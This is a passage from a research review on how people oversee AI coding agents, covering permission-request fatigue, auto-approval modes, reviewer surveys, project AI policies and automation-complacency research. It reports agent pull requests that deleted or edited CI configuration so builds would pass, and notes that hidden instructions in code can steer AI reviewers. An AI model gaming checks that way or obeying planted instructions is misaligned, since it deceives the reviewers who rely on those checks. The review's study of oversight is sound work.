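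Both readings suit Anthropic's interests, because it sells an agent that is more useful when it can work for hours without stopping. In February, the company advised policymakers against requiring human approval of every action. In August, it used the evidence of careless approval to justify making auto mode the default. In that mode, an AI system checks actions in place of the user. Both times, Anthropic concluded that people should approve fewer individual actions. Its interest in that conclusion doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't check them because the sessions are private.

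The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests. A reviewer who approves 97 percent could be rejecting harmless requests and still miss the dangerous one.

The interruption rate isn't clear evidence of vigilance either, because it is measured per turn and turns vary in length. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last two. If the new user interrupts 5 percent of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9 percent, the new user interrupts five times per 100 minutes of work and the experienced user 4.5 times. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

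People also interrupt for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so a change in the number of interruptions doesn't directly measure a change in attention.

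### A dangerous command among the requests

The strongest evidence that people approve permission requests by reflex is an experiment that Anthropic reported in August. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

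Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the habituation that researchers suspect in pull-request review, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early on. The decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones clicking fastest.

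The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment, where a deleted file would do them no harm. A maintainer whose own calendar program could be damaged might read more closely, so 13.6 percent may not be the rate for ordinary work.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

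In its earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious about replacing human approval. Auto mode had let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and the company called the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic recommended human review for high-stakes infrastructure in both articles.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Future figures on automatic approval will therefore reflect that default as well as users' trust in the agent.

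An independent experiment also found that people approve actions they should stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and travel plans. One group approved each action, another relied on automatic review, and a third wrote rules in advance.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports in its summary that the rules set by people in the third group blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of these rules only told the assistant to ask, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The whole task had only 18 actions, so too many requests can't explain this. Some people probably didn't recognise the overreach when they saw it.

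### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that both readings describe part of what developers do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee's complaint that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" resembles the notification fatigue that dependency bots cause.

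But 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. If these answers are accurate, they were skimming routine requests and concentrating on risky ones. The testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't manage this, but they were different people in an artificial setting. People may also overestimate how careful they are.

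Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61 percent versus 67 percent, a difference that could easily be chance). A team that requires thorough pull-request review therefore can't assume that its developers also check what agents do on their machines.

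Developers who gave agents more autonomy generally approved more without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

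In the same survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. These answers suggest that the two readings are compatible, since developers may actively monitor whether the agent is solving the right problem while approving its individual actions by reflex.

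### What outsiders can check

Public data on real sessions are scarce. The best independent source is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers agreed to publish their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of that dataset with other published logs, 20,574 sessions in total. By comparison, a single chart in Anthropic's February study used 500,000 sessions.

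In the public *SWE-chat* data, Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The rate was stable over the months of the study, but this doesn't test whether individuals interrupt more as they gain experience. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, so users interrupted it more often than it asked. Anthropic had reported the opposite. The two datasets may differ in their users and in what they count as a question.

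Once the agent had finished, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it while it was working. They were evidently checking the results, but a correction at that stage can't undo a deleted database or a leaked key.

Researchers could distinguish reflex from active monitoring by following the same users from their first sessions and counting interruptions per minute of agent work on tasks of similar difficulty. They would also need to measure whether people stop harmful actions more often than harmless ones, and whether they stop the harmful ones in time. Anthropic's experiment measured only whether testers rejected a request. A fuller experiment would place simulated dangerous actions in developers' own projects, with their consent, and include users who approve automatically but say they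 are watching.

Measuring how long each request stays on the screen would also be useful. If developers approve a command to delete files as quickly as one to list them, they are probably not reading either command.

### Several agents at once

Watching is harder when a developer runs several agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly did this. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and one had used a cloud service to run 20. Participants spread windows across their screens and looked for small signs of activity, such as a blinking dot, but still missed errors and requests for clarification. After concentrating on one window, one participant couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another.

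People can't realistically read everything an agent produces. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output for a single task. Reading that much takes about 13 minutes at 238 words a minute, which they give as the average adult reading speed. Reading the output of three agents takes 40 minutes, and code is slower to read than ordinary prose.

The researchers then built a dashboard that planned the work, summarised each session and highlighted agents that needed attention. Sixteen developers completed short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they finished tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest. They also said keeping track took less effort, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard could show developers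 which agent was waiting, but they still had to open that agent's session to judge what it had done.

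## What are teams doing to keep reviewing agents' work, and does it help?

A dashboard can help a developer follow several agents, but someone still has to review their changes. Since 2025, many teams have responded by writing rules for AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found such policies in 245 of GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83 percent permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 15 percent forbade it. In an earlier sample of 118 policies, from *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), 78 percent were permissive, so there is no sign of a general move towards bans.

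Most of these rules are new. Of 92 policy files devoted entirely to AI, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. A policy records only what a project asks for, so separate evidence is needed to show whether contributors comply and whether reviewers then read more carefully.

### Limiting what arrives

Some projects cap the number of pull requests a person can have open, much as Dependabot limits its own. Kilo Code, a coding tool, has a limit of three. The PocketBase project, whose software stores data for apps, has temporarily closed pull requests to everyone except existing collaborators, blaming "recent LLM spam". Other projects accept contributions only by invitation, so an insider has to vouch for each newcomer. The Ghostty terminal project blocks people who sent bad AI work and keeps a public list of them that other projects can use.

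These measures are still rare in written policies. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures, including only three caps, three closures to outside pull requests and three public denouncements. Closing poor pull requests with little or no review (91) and banning users (39) were far more common.

Limits on individuals do little if most of the unwanted work comes from people who send one pull request each. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI work. It found 1,786 in 76 repositories, from 1,074 authors, and the typical author had sent only one. A cap of three would have stopped very few. If every project had banned each author after the first offence, the bans could have prevented at most the 712 pull requests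 that came after an author's first, or 40 percent. However, the count leaves out any pull requests that actual bans may already have prevented.

Closing a channel for submissions reduces the work that comes through it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in January 2026, curl, a tool for transferring data, ended its six-year programme of paying for reports of security holes. The share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, so maintainers had to read three to five times as many reports to find a real problem. These figures explain the decision, but they don't measure how many real security holes went unreported afterwards.

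### Closing quickly, and the cost to newcomers

In Raskin and colleagues' sample, 98 percent of the pull requests were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed 90 percent of these, and bots and the submitters closed the rest. Closing pull requests quickly protects reviewers' time if the judgements are right. But for 117 pull requests, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and for 82 it was the submitter's profile. Maintainers gave no reason for 439, about a quarter of the total, although the paper's abstract says they gave none for most.

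Only 4 percent of authors protested, but the other closures weren't necessarily fair, because a newcomer whose honest work is labeled "slop" may leave without objecting. Nobody checked how many of these authors had used AI, so the rate of false accusations is unknown.

Afroz and colleagues looked for wider effects in 294 repositories with more than two million pull requests and issues. They used a statistical model to project earlier trends into 2025 and compared the projection with what happened. Projects received more pull requests but merged a smaller share, and the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent below the projection. That fall may reflect worse submissions, stricter treatment of good ones, or both, and the model can't separate these causes.

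A project loses little code in the short run by turning casual contributors away. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an older study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49 percent of all contributors but made under 2 percent of commits. The larger loss may come years later, because today's maintainers often began as casual contributors. The paper also cites a survey in which about 30 percent of people who had a pull request declined said the experience had discouraged them.

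### Who bears the cost, according to reviewers

Two papers from October 2026 report what reviewers want instead. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers workload and fairness, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers trust and evidence. Both come from the same team and describe the same recruitment and the same 239 people in 31 countries, so they count as one survey.

The researchers recruited respondents by email from active open-source projects and through LinkedIn. 78 percent of respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were AI-written. Many questions came in pairs, asking first about human-written changes and then about AI-written ones. This allows comparison of each person's two answers, but the fixed order may have encouraged people to exaggerate the difference.

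Reviewers said that much of the extra work fell to them. Seventy-eight percent had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58 percent described the increase as moderate or significant. Of the 128 who gave usable answers about differences in effort, 43 percent said low-effort AI submissions left them to do the author's debugging and checking. One reviewer objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The survey didn't measure anyone's time, so it doesn't show whether that ratio is accurate.

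The table shows how the same people answered for human-written and AI-written changes. The last row is from *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and the others are from *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
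| Blocks approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Likely to accept a refactoring that passed CI without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

In a survey, reviewers said they want to work through an agent's logic themselves, the kind of checking that takes the most attention, but public records suggest that reviewers often don't. Half of the ag

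' pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied had no review comments. Some projects often merged agents' refactorings unreviewed, even though refactoring is the kind of change for which survey respondents were most wary of AI compared with people. The respondents and the reviewers in the public records are different groups, and a reviewer can reason carefully without leaving a comment. Still, the survey is better evidence of what reviewers think they should do than of what they do.

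### Asking contributors to disclose AI use

About half of the policies (49 percent) require contributors to disclose AI use, usually in the description of the pull request. Projects disagree on the details. The Linux kernel project recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model, to avoid advertising companies' products. Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to remove tags that name an AI tool as co-author.

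There is some evidence that policies affect behaviour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026) found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer exchanges during review. This is the closest thing to a measured benefit for any of these rules, but it is only an association, since projects that write policies may already have had more attentive reviewers. A longer exchange can also mean that the reviewer had to press the contributor for an explanation.

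Disclosure of AI use seems to work worst for the people it is most meant to catch. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, 13.9 percent of authors disclosed it at the start and another 1.6 percent did so after a maintainer asked. Not every project required disclosure, and a well-prepared pull request with a disclosure would be less likely to be in the sample. But a maintainer who relied on disclosure to find slop would have missed about 85 percent of it.

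It is also unclear whether labelling code as AI-written makes reviewers more careful. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no detectable effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. In a laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, participants who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. However, they were repairing the code, not deciding whether to merge it.

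Disclosing AI use may put honest contributors at a disadvantage. If reviewers trust AI-written changes less, a volunteer who admits that an agent wrote a fix can expect more questions than one who keeps quiet. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) treats attribution as strategic communication rather than simple transparency. The Deno project, which develops a program for running JavaScript, tries to reverse the incentive. It promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but threatens to reject pull requests suspected of hiding it. This policy doesn't protect people wrongly suspected of using AI.

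### Proof of testing and an accountable person

Two-thirds of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as testing the change and being able to explain it. Forty-three percent make the human contributor responsible for the result. These rules shift work from the reviewer to the contributor. For the calendar fix, the volunteer might have to show the program's output for a summer meeting in Santiago before the maintainer reads the code.

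Reviewers in the survey picked the two things they would find most useful to receive with a pull request. For AI-written work, 34 percent chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16 percent for human-written work. Interest in a summary of which parts were generated and which were edited by hand was also higher for AI-written work, at 36 percent compared with 12 percent. About 13 percent wanted a named maintenance owner in both cases, so reviewers seem to want somebody to accept responsibility for the change rather than just be named as its owner.

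But a contributor can have an agent write the statement too. A conversation is harder to fake, which may be why 28 percent of policies forbid AI in comments and other communication even though most allow it in code. When respondents judged newcomers' AI-written pull requests, 82 percent gave great weight to a professional response to the first feedback and 81 percent to evidence of testing. Only 23 percent gave great weight to an active GitHub profile, although some projects close pull requests based on the author's profile.

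Requiring proof is also kinder to newcomers than closing their work. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted low-effort AI work, 56 percent of respondents would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and 38 percent would want them to discuss the problem before submitting code. Only 13 percent would close a pull request because it appeared to be unedited AI output. Respondents may be less generous after reviewing many bad pull requests than their survey answers suggest. About 28 percent of those who explained how their communication had changed said it had already become more transactional and less like mentoring.

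This makes proof and ownership rules plausible, but they are untested. The survey shows that reviewers want them, but it doesn't show that the resulting changes have fewer faults. Rahman and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers who get only an AI label with reviewers who also get evidence from the project, and measuring how many defects each group finds.

### Reading some changes and not others

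Teams can also save attention by deciding which changes need a person to review them. Of the 171 respondents who proposed a usable team rule, 15 percent wanted to send risky changes to a particular expert or stakeholder, such as the owner of the login code. A third of them wanted the required evidence to depend on the type of change. For example, a contributor might have to supply a plan for undoing a database change, but not for undoing a spelling correction.

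A reviewer with five hours for 100 agent-written changes has three minutes for each, or seven and a half if she reads only the 40 riskiest. If one in 50 of the other 60 contains a serious fault, she will leave about one such fault unread. That may be worthwhile, since she could easily have missed it in three minutes anyway, but it depends on choosing the right 40.

Reviewers' own sense of risk may not be a safe guide to which changes need review. In the survey, 62 percent of respondents said they were likely to accept AI-written additions to the tests without further explanation if the build passed, compared with 5 percent for security-sensitive code. Projects also skip review most often for agents' changes to tests. Choosing what to review by immediate risk can therefore weaken the tests that those choices rely on.

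Meta's RADAR is the best-documented example at a company, but the published saving in review time measures only speed. Judging the effect on attention would require knowing whether reviewers spent the saved time on the remaining changes and found more faults in them.

### Machine checks before a person looks

Survey respondents' most common requirement before reviewing an AI-written change was that it pass CI or tests (67 percent). This spares people from reading code that doesn't run, but it is a weak filter for other problems. Maintainers in Raskin and colleagues' sample cited a failed build for only 42 pull requests, compared with 122 for changes that made no sense to them.

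An agent can also get past the build check by changing it. Raskin and colleagues describe a pull request that removed the CI configuration so that the build would pass, and another that edited the workflow. A team that starts human review only after the build passes therefore needs a separate rule for changes to the build's settings.

Some projects let bots turn away pull requests. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, automatically closes those without proof of testing. Transformers, a library for running AI models, has a bot that flags new accounts and people who copy unusually many repositories in a day. The Transformers rule is riskier for honest newcomers, since everyone new to GitHub has a new account. Vitest, a testing tool, labels apparently automated submissions "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. Raskin and colleagues' data don't include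 a published false-alarm rate for any of these bots.

A language model can also review the code first, so that people can concentrate on design. Only 18 of the 200 respondents who described changes in their practice mentioned using AI this way. It also creates work, since somebody has to sort through the many suggestions that authors don't adopt. And it doesn't ensure that a person will review the code afterward. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell even as AI review spread.

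## Why does attention move, and do the same causes act on agents?

People may stop reading changes because their attention does more good elsewhere, because they have grown complacent about the machine, because they have too much to read, or because they assume somebody else is checking. Each reason calls for a different response. A team can leave things as they are if reviewers have only stopped checking what the tests already check, but it needs fewer changes or more reviewers if they have too much to read.

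### When skipping a change makes sense

Reading a change is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than the cost of reading. A person should therefore inspect a change when

p(1 − d) · h · L > c

- **p** is the defect rate, the share of changes with a serious fault.
- **d** is the machine's catch rate, the share of those faults that tests or bots find first.
- **h** is the human's catch rate, the share of the remaining faults that a reviewer would find.
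- **L** is the loss from a fault that gets through.
- **c** is the cost of reading the change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one change in ten has a fault (p = 0.10) and a reviewer finds half of the faults that the machine missed (h = 0.5). A fault that gets through costs $2,000, and reading a change costs $40.

| Average per change, in dollars | No machine | d = 0.7 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
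| Loss that reading prevents | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Total cost if nobody reads | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| Total cost if somebody reads | 140 | 70 | 100 |

Without CI, a reviewer's reading might cost 40 dollars and save 100. If CI then finds 70 percent of the faults, the same reading saves only 30 dollars, less than it costs, so the reviewer is right to stop. This probably explains part of the fall in review comments after teams adopted CI, because authors learned from failed builds about problems that reviewers previously had to point out.

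If the machine's catch rate falls to 40 percent, perhaps because nobody writes tests for new features, reading saves 60 dollars and is worthwhile again. A team that doesn't notice will keep skipping it, which costs 120 dollars per change instead of 100.

The team could easily miss the drop. If it merges 20 changes a month unread, at most one fault gets through in about 88 percent of months at the higher catch rate and about 66 percent at the lower one. Planting known faults, as Hejderup and Gousios did in libraries, would reveal the drop sooner.

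Sensible and complacent reviewers behave alike while the machine works well. When it gets worse, only the sensible ones start reading again. Repository studies rarely capture the point when this happens.

### Research on complacency

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before CI. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considered operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator can't follow the system's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

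She noted that even a highly motivated person can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A developer who clicks through permission requests may likewise not notice what they are approving.

Bainbridge also expected supervisors to lose the skills they need in an emergency, because skills fade without practice. The first supervisors of an automated plant had run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most training for their supervisors.

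Her argument applies better to some kinds of software work than to others. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while a pull request waits until somebody opens it. The half-hour limit therefore matters more for a developer who watches an agent work than for a reviewer who reads one change at a time.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the effect on 40 people in a flight simulation. In four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught was constant for some participants, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed.

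However, when monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very well, regardless of the system's reliability. They were evidently able to watch the system, but turned their attention to other work when they had some. Reviewers usually have their own code to write, and a CI service that nearly always passes is as steady as the constant system in the experiment. But short simulator sessions can't show how large the effect is in code review.

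*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. The calendar's maintainer might overlook the Chilean case because the review bot didn't mention it, or accept a wrong correction because the bot suggested it. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, so a policy that only tells reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much.

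The best match among the findings on agents is the experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command. The 400 repeat reviewers in AIDev are a weaker match, because the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Approval rates rose by nine to ten percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, and an improvement in one product can't explain all three increases. But all three products received updates that year, and the estimate for Cursor, based on only ten reviewer-agent pairs, showed a fall in approval.

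Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". The inspection rule is a fairer test because it counts skipping as a mistake only if the benefit of reading would have outweighed the effort. By that standard, failing to reject the dangerous command was in principle a clear mistake, because rejecting it took one click, although the testers had nothing of their own to lose.

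*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that Bainbridge's ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It added one from cloud computing, where cheap computing power lets developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. Easily generated code could have the same effect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the people who design training and procedures, who tend to treat variation in human performance as a fault although their own solutions depend on it. For instance, a review checklist makes reviewers more consistent, but the reviewer who asks about Chile has probably gone beyond the list.

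### Overload and shared responsibility

If overload is the cause, people should do as much reviewing in total as before but give each change less attention. This fits the company where the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the number to review doubled. Complacency may also have contributed, since participants in the flight simulation became complacent only when they had other tasks.

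Overload changes the inspection rule by raising c, the cost of reading a change, because a longer queue means more changes compete for each hour of a reviewer's time. If c rises from 40 to 70 dollars, she should skip even the changes where reading would save 60 dollars. The team would then let more faults through, even though it was using its time as well as it could.

Shared responsibility is a different problem, because each checker may look less closely when there are others. If three people each independently find half of the faults, together they find 87.5 percent. If each relies on the others and finds only a fifth, together they find about 49 percent, slightly less than one careful person would find alone.

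Several earlier findings fit this explanation. Maintainers merge library updates without reading them, although the library's own developers have often not reviewed all the code either. An agent's pull request may go through checks by the person who invoked the agent, a CI service, an AI reviewer and a colleague, and each check seems to make the others less necessary. But no repository study has varied the number of checkers and measured how closely each one looked, so this is the least tested of the four explanations.

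### People who look and still miss the fault

All four explanations concern how much people read. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reading helps. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In two others, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code was correct. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

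Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They relied on the automatic checks alone in only six cases. More often, they checked the wrong things. In 23 cases, they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to check. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

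In five of the 35 cases where participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, they didn't recognise what it meant. They were also poor judges of their own success, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect.

These results give a rough idea of h, the human's catch rate. In the earlier example, if the machine catches 40 percent of defects and the human catches them at the participants' average rate, reading would save 47 dollars, just over the 40 it costs. Beginners, who fixed 17 percent of the defects, would save 20 dollars, and advanced programmers, who fixed 57 percent, would save almost 69. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The tasks were short and artificial, and success ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the defect, so no single value of h would suit every kind of change.

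The human catch rate can also improve. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent.

Seeing a failure may have briefly helped participants catch silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This resembles the flight simulation, where people stayed more alert when reliability varied. But the 11 later cases came from only six people, and overall, participants detected defects at about the same rate before and after a visible failure.

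### How agents differ from earlier tools

An agent's changes vary more than Dependabot's. Dependabot's updates are similar enough that a maintainer who has merged a hundred of them has some idea what to expect from the next one. An agent may correct a spelling mistake today and rewrite the login system tomorrow, and its success with the first is little evidence that it will succeed with the second. Relying on habit is therefore more dangerous with agents than the experience with dependency bots suggests. Varied work might hold people's attention better, but in the Python experiment one correct result seemed to be enough to make people less watchful.

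The danger is also greater when an agent writes both the code and the tests, because both can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose half of an agent's faults are slips, of which its tests catch 70 percent, and half are misunderstandings of the task, of which they catch 20 percent. The overall catch rate is then 45 percent, and reading the change saves 55 dollars. A team that assumed the tests caught 70 percent of all faults would wrongly skip reading it. With CI, people usually wrote both the code and the tests, but a colleague could write the test without sharing the author's misunderstanding.

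The older explanation of overload applies more strongly to agents because they increase the volume of code to review. CI let teams handle more pull requests, but people still had to write them. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues observed that review capacity grows with the number of reviewers, while AI multiplies every developer's output.

The fast improvement of agents, by contrast, weakens the pessimistic reading of earlier automation's history. Agents improve with each new model, whereas a set of tests improves only when somebody adds to it. *The End of Code Review* reports that GPT-4 solved about 1.7 percent of tasks in an early test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and that the best agents solved more than 70 percent by late 2025.

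If the defect rate in the example fell from 10 to 3 percent, reading would save just 18 dollars, even if the machine caught only 40 percent of defects. Reviewers who read less may therefore be responding correctly to better agents. But people also give better agents more important work, which raises the loss from a fault, and the remaining faults may be harder to see.

An agent can also answer questions about its work, which a CI service can't. The maintainer can ask what the calendar fix does in Chile in December and test the answer. This could make reading easier and more effective, and so make oversight of agents better than oversight of earlier tools. But the benefit depends on the question, as the participants found when they asked the agent for a general check. A fluent explanation may also make a reviewer less suspicious, as practitioners say polished code does.

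Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them in a way and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agent that fixes fifteen lines and answers a question about them can meet that condition, but one that rewrites thousands of lines overnight probably can't.

### The case for ending most human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues that human review of agents' code offers little assurance. The code looks right and the tests pass, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines will struggle to find a subtle fault. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper by Microsoft researchers whose title includes the claim that code reviews "do not find bugs". The reviewer therefore approves changes she hasn't really checked, while the queue grows as the agents improve.

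Review also takes developers at large organisations 10 to 15 percent of their working hours, and they often wait more than a day for comments on their own changes. As agents find more of the faults, human reviewers have fewer left to find, but reading a change takes them as long as before. Monperrus concludes that for routine changes, the benefit of human review no longer justifies the time.

The inspection rule shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the defect rate is still 10 percent, AI reviewers and tests catch 90 percent of faults, and a person would find 40 percent of the rest. Reading a change then saves 8 dollars on average but costs 40, and is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than 10,000 dollars. This leads to roughly the policy Monperrus recommends, in which people review only high-stakes changes.

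But the conclusion depends on the 90 percent figure, which *The End of Code Review* bases on earlier studies rather than its own measurements. Monperrus suggests having several independent agents review each change and merging it only if all of them approve. If three agents each miss 30 percent of faults independently, all three will miss only 2.7 percent. If they tend to miss the same faults, all three could miss as many as 30 percent. Monperrus acknowledges this risk when one family of models both writes and reviews code, and recommends specialised models for security. An attacker can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in the code, and there is no complete defence against that.

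Part of the argument is also circular. People may approve without reading because their managers give them too much to review. Their low catch rate is then as much a reason to reduce the load as to remove the reviewers. The rate isn't fixed, since participants in the Python experiment nearly doubled their success after feedback.

Review also spreads knowledge through a team. Monperrus expects agents to do this by writing explanations when changes are merged, but he considers the loss of informal conversation a risk and proposes pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. He would leave architectural questions to design documents and separate architecture reviews, since reviewers of individual changes seldom raise them. This fits the earlier finding that reviewers did not discuss architecture in most reviews of architecturally important changes.

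Bodkin and colleagues agree that approving AI-written code without understanding it is meaningless, but they want organisations to restore the understanding. They are concerned about AI companies that use AI to build new AI systems, where they see a move away from human code review. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The possible loss from a hidden fault in such a system is far above any ordinary threshold, so even under Monperrus's rule, a person should review many of these changes.

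### A theory in which the team decides

Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these positions. They collected 38,709 public articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label a sample of 3,100, and then built a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. The theory's main claim is that the reviewers' skills and how the team organises their work, not AI itself, determine whether review gets better or worse.

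When there is more code to review, the heavier load makes reviewers read less closely and feel less motivated, so they find fewer faults. Polished code has a similar effect because it looks safe. Sceptical reviewers read more closely, but also more slowly. Even a careful reviewer is at a disadvantage with an agent's code, because there may be no person who can explain why it is written that way.

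The team can influence several of these links. One practitioner reported that review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors know that they own the result. Such a ban directly addresses shared responsibility. Sending people only the risky changes, rather than every change, can also shorten the wait for a merge.

Other links form loops. People who read superficially learn less about the code, which makes their next review harder. If they also write less code, they lose some of the skill that reviewing requires. Bainbridge expected much the same of plant operators.

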